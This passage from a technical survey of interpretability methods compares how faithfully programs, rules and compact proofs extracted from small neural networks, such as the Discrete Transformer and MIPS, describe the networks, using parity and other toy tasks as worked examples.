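*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to transformers by changing the architecture. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number stored in its own place, so variables can't overlap. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small feedforward unit reads just two numbers. Early in training, every part may read a mixture of variables. A temperature setting then falls from 10 to 0.1, which forces each part to read particular variables instead of a mixture.

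The extraction treats the parts separately. For each head, Zhang and colleagues check whether it always looks a fixed distance back, or always at the largest or smallest recent value. For each feedforward unit, they record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a formula. They then trace the variables back from the output and assemble the code. For the parity of the last two bits, x and y, this gave

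v = 3.57\*(y - 0.41)\*(x - 0.41) - 0.61

output = -0.56\*v + 0.17\*x + 0.17\*y

Here we have combined two heads that both fetch y. Multiplying out gives roughly 0.99\*x + 0.99\*y - 2\*x\*y + 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to x + y - 2\*x\*y, which is exactly xor for bits. The simplified formula is far easier to recognise, but it no longer contains the intermediate variable v, so the most readable version shows less of the network's steps.

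Even the first version is less certain than it looks. If the feedforward unit consists of ReLUs, its output is piecewise linear, so it can't multiply two numbers exactly over a continuous range. The formula with a product can still be exact on the data, because two bits allow only four inputs. But many formulas fit those four points, and symbolic regression chooses among them by simplicity. At this level the method is pedagogical again, because it treats the feedforward unit as a black box.

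The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. They were almost always right on binary addition (99%) and balanced brackets (98%), but failed on binary division by three (67%) and the motion of a particle in a magnetic field (2%). The method also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot represent.

Such programs may not explain ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues show that a network's architecture strongly affects which algorithm it learns. Their network normally found the larger of two numbers with a feedforward computation, x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). Without feedforward units, it learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. In another task, the output normally followed the rule y_t = y_(t-1) - y_(t-2) + x_t. When the researchers hid the last two outputs, the network learned the equivalent rule y_t = -y_(t-3) + x_t + x_(t-1).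 An unrestricted transformer could use any of these methods or a different one.

An extraction from a Discrete Transformer is thus good evidence about that Discrete Transformer, which is enough for someone willing to use one in place of an ordinary network. As an explanation of an ordinary network, the extracted program is only a candidate and still has to be tested against that network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives up some expressive power. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

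### The four extractions compared

| extraction | agreement of outputs | tests inside the network | evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RASP programs, Huang and colleagues | at least 90% of whole outputs, 95% on average | each variable starts as a known path; pruning removes paths, but only outputs decide success | line counts, library entries, the researchers' own readings |
| attention programs, Hayes and colleagues | overlap of attention weights; perplexity; six sets of questions | programs replace attention weights, with deletion and wrong programs as controls | Python code, sorted into types by a language model |
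| MIPS, Michaud and colleagues | correct on all test data for 32 of 62 tasks | the program's states come from clusters of hidden states | short code, with versions before and after simplification |
| Discrete Transformer, Zhang and colleagues | fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | each head and feedforward unit is fitted separately | line counts and simplified formulas |

The most realistic networks have the weakest evidence of faithfulness. MIPS comes closest to comparing intermediate values, but only for networks that it has made as small as possible. The attention programs are the only ones that apply to ordinary language models, and they describe one part of each head without using the head's input. D-RASP lies between the two, because its networks are trained in the ordinary way but are small and perform artificial tasks. The last column includes no test in which people had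 to use an extracted program to predict an output or find a fault.

### Exact rules and shorter ones

NN2Rules, a method from 2022, converts a ReLU network with discrete inputs into a list of if-then rules that gives the network's prediction on every possible input. This helps an auditor who has to show that a network never makes a certain decision. But the rules don't preserve the network's intermediate steps, and the list can become extremely long.

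How much the match falls when we shorten a rule list depends on the function. Each of the four rules for three-bit parity covers one input, so if the default output is 0, each rule we drop lowers the match by 12.5 percentage points. With 20 bits, keeping half of the 524,288 rules gives a match of only 75%. A rule list for majority is easier to shorten. For three bits, an exact list has three rules with two conditions each, such as "if x1 and x2, then 1", while the single rule "if x1, then 1" already matches on 75% of inputs.

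A curve of match against program length shows the trade-off better than a single program does. Huang and colleagues draw such curves by varying λ, then publish the shortest program with a match of at least 90%. A stricter threshold could select a program with more steps, but the choice often matters little in their case. For 10 of 21 networks, all pruning runs above the threshold gave the same program, and for 17 the runs gave larger or smaller versions of the published set of connections.

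A program's length can also depend more on the size of the network than on the difficulty of the task. Zhang and colleagues extracted a 78-line program from a large Discrete Transformer that adds the last two numbers. It was that long because several parts of the network did the same thing. When they penalised large output weights during training, the extracted program had 22 lines. But the penalty produced a different network with less duplication, so the shorter program is not a better description of the first network. A faithful account of the first network may have to mention the duplicates.

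### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

Compact proofs offer a way to reward short explanations only if they fit the network. Wu and colleagues use them to bound the accuracy of networks that combine permutations. In the earlier *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues prove such bounds for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof while keeping the bound close to the true accuracy.

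Our three programs show why this is harder than comparing outputs. We can extend the parity network to 20 bits by using 20 hidden units, where unit k computes ReLU(s - k + 1), and output weights of 1, -2, 2, -2 and so on. A proof that runs every input takes 1,048,576 tests. COUNT lets us shorten the proof by checking that all 400 weights into the hidden units are equal, which means that only the sum s matters, and then testing the 21 possible sums. SEQUENTIAL and TABLE also match the network perfectly, but they don't shorten the proof, because no part of the network groups inputs by a running xor or a row number.

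A short proof is not the same as a readable program. It also concerns accuracy on the task, so it doesn't directly cover parts of the network that don't affect the answer. The greater practical difficulty is that trained weights are never exactly equal. Suppose each weight into the hidden units may be off by 0.01. With 20 inputs, a hidden unit can be wrong by up to 0.2. The absolute values of the output weights add up to 39, so the proof has to allow for an error of 39 \* 0.2 = 7.8 in the output. An error of 0.5 is enough to change the answer, so the proof guarantees nothing, even though most of the small errors would probably cancel in practice. In the three-bit network, the same inaccuracy adds up to at most 5 \* 0.03 = 0.15, and the proof succeeds. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of small, patternless errors as a main obstacle to compact proofs for larger networks.
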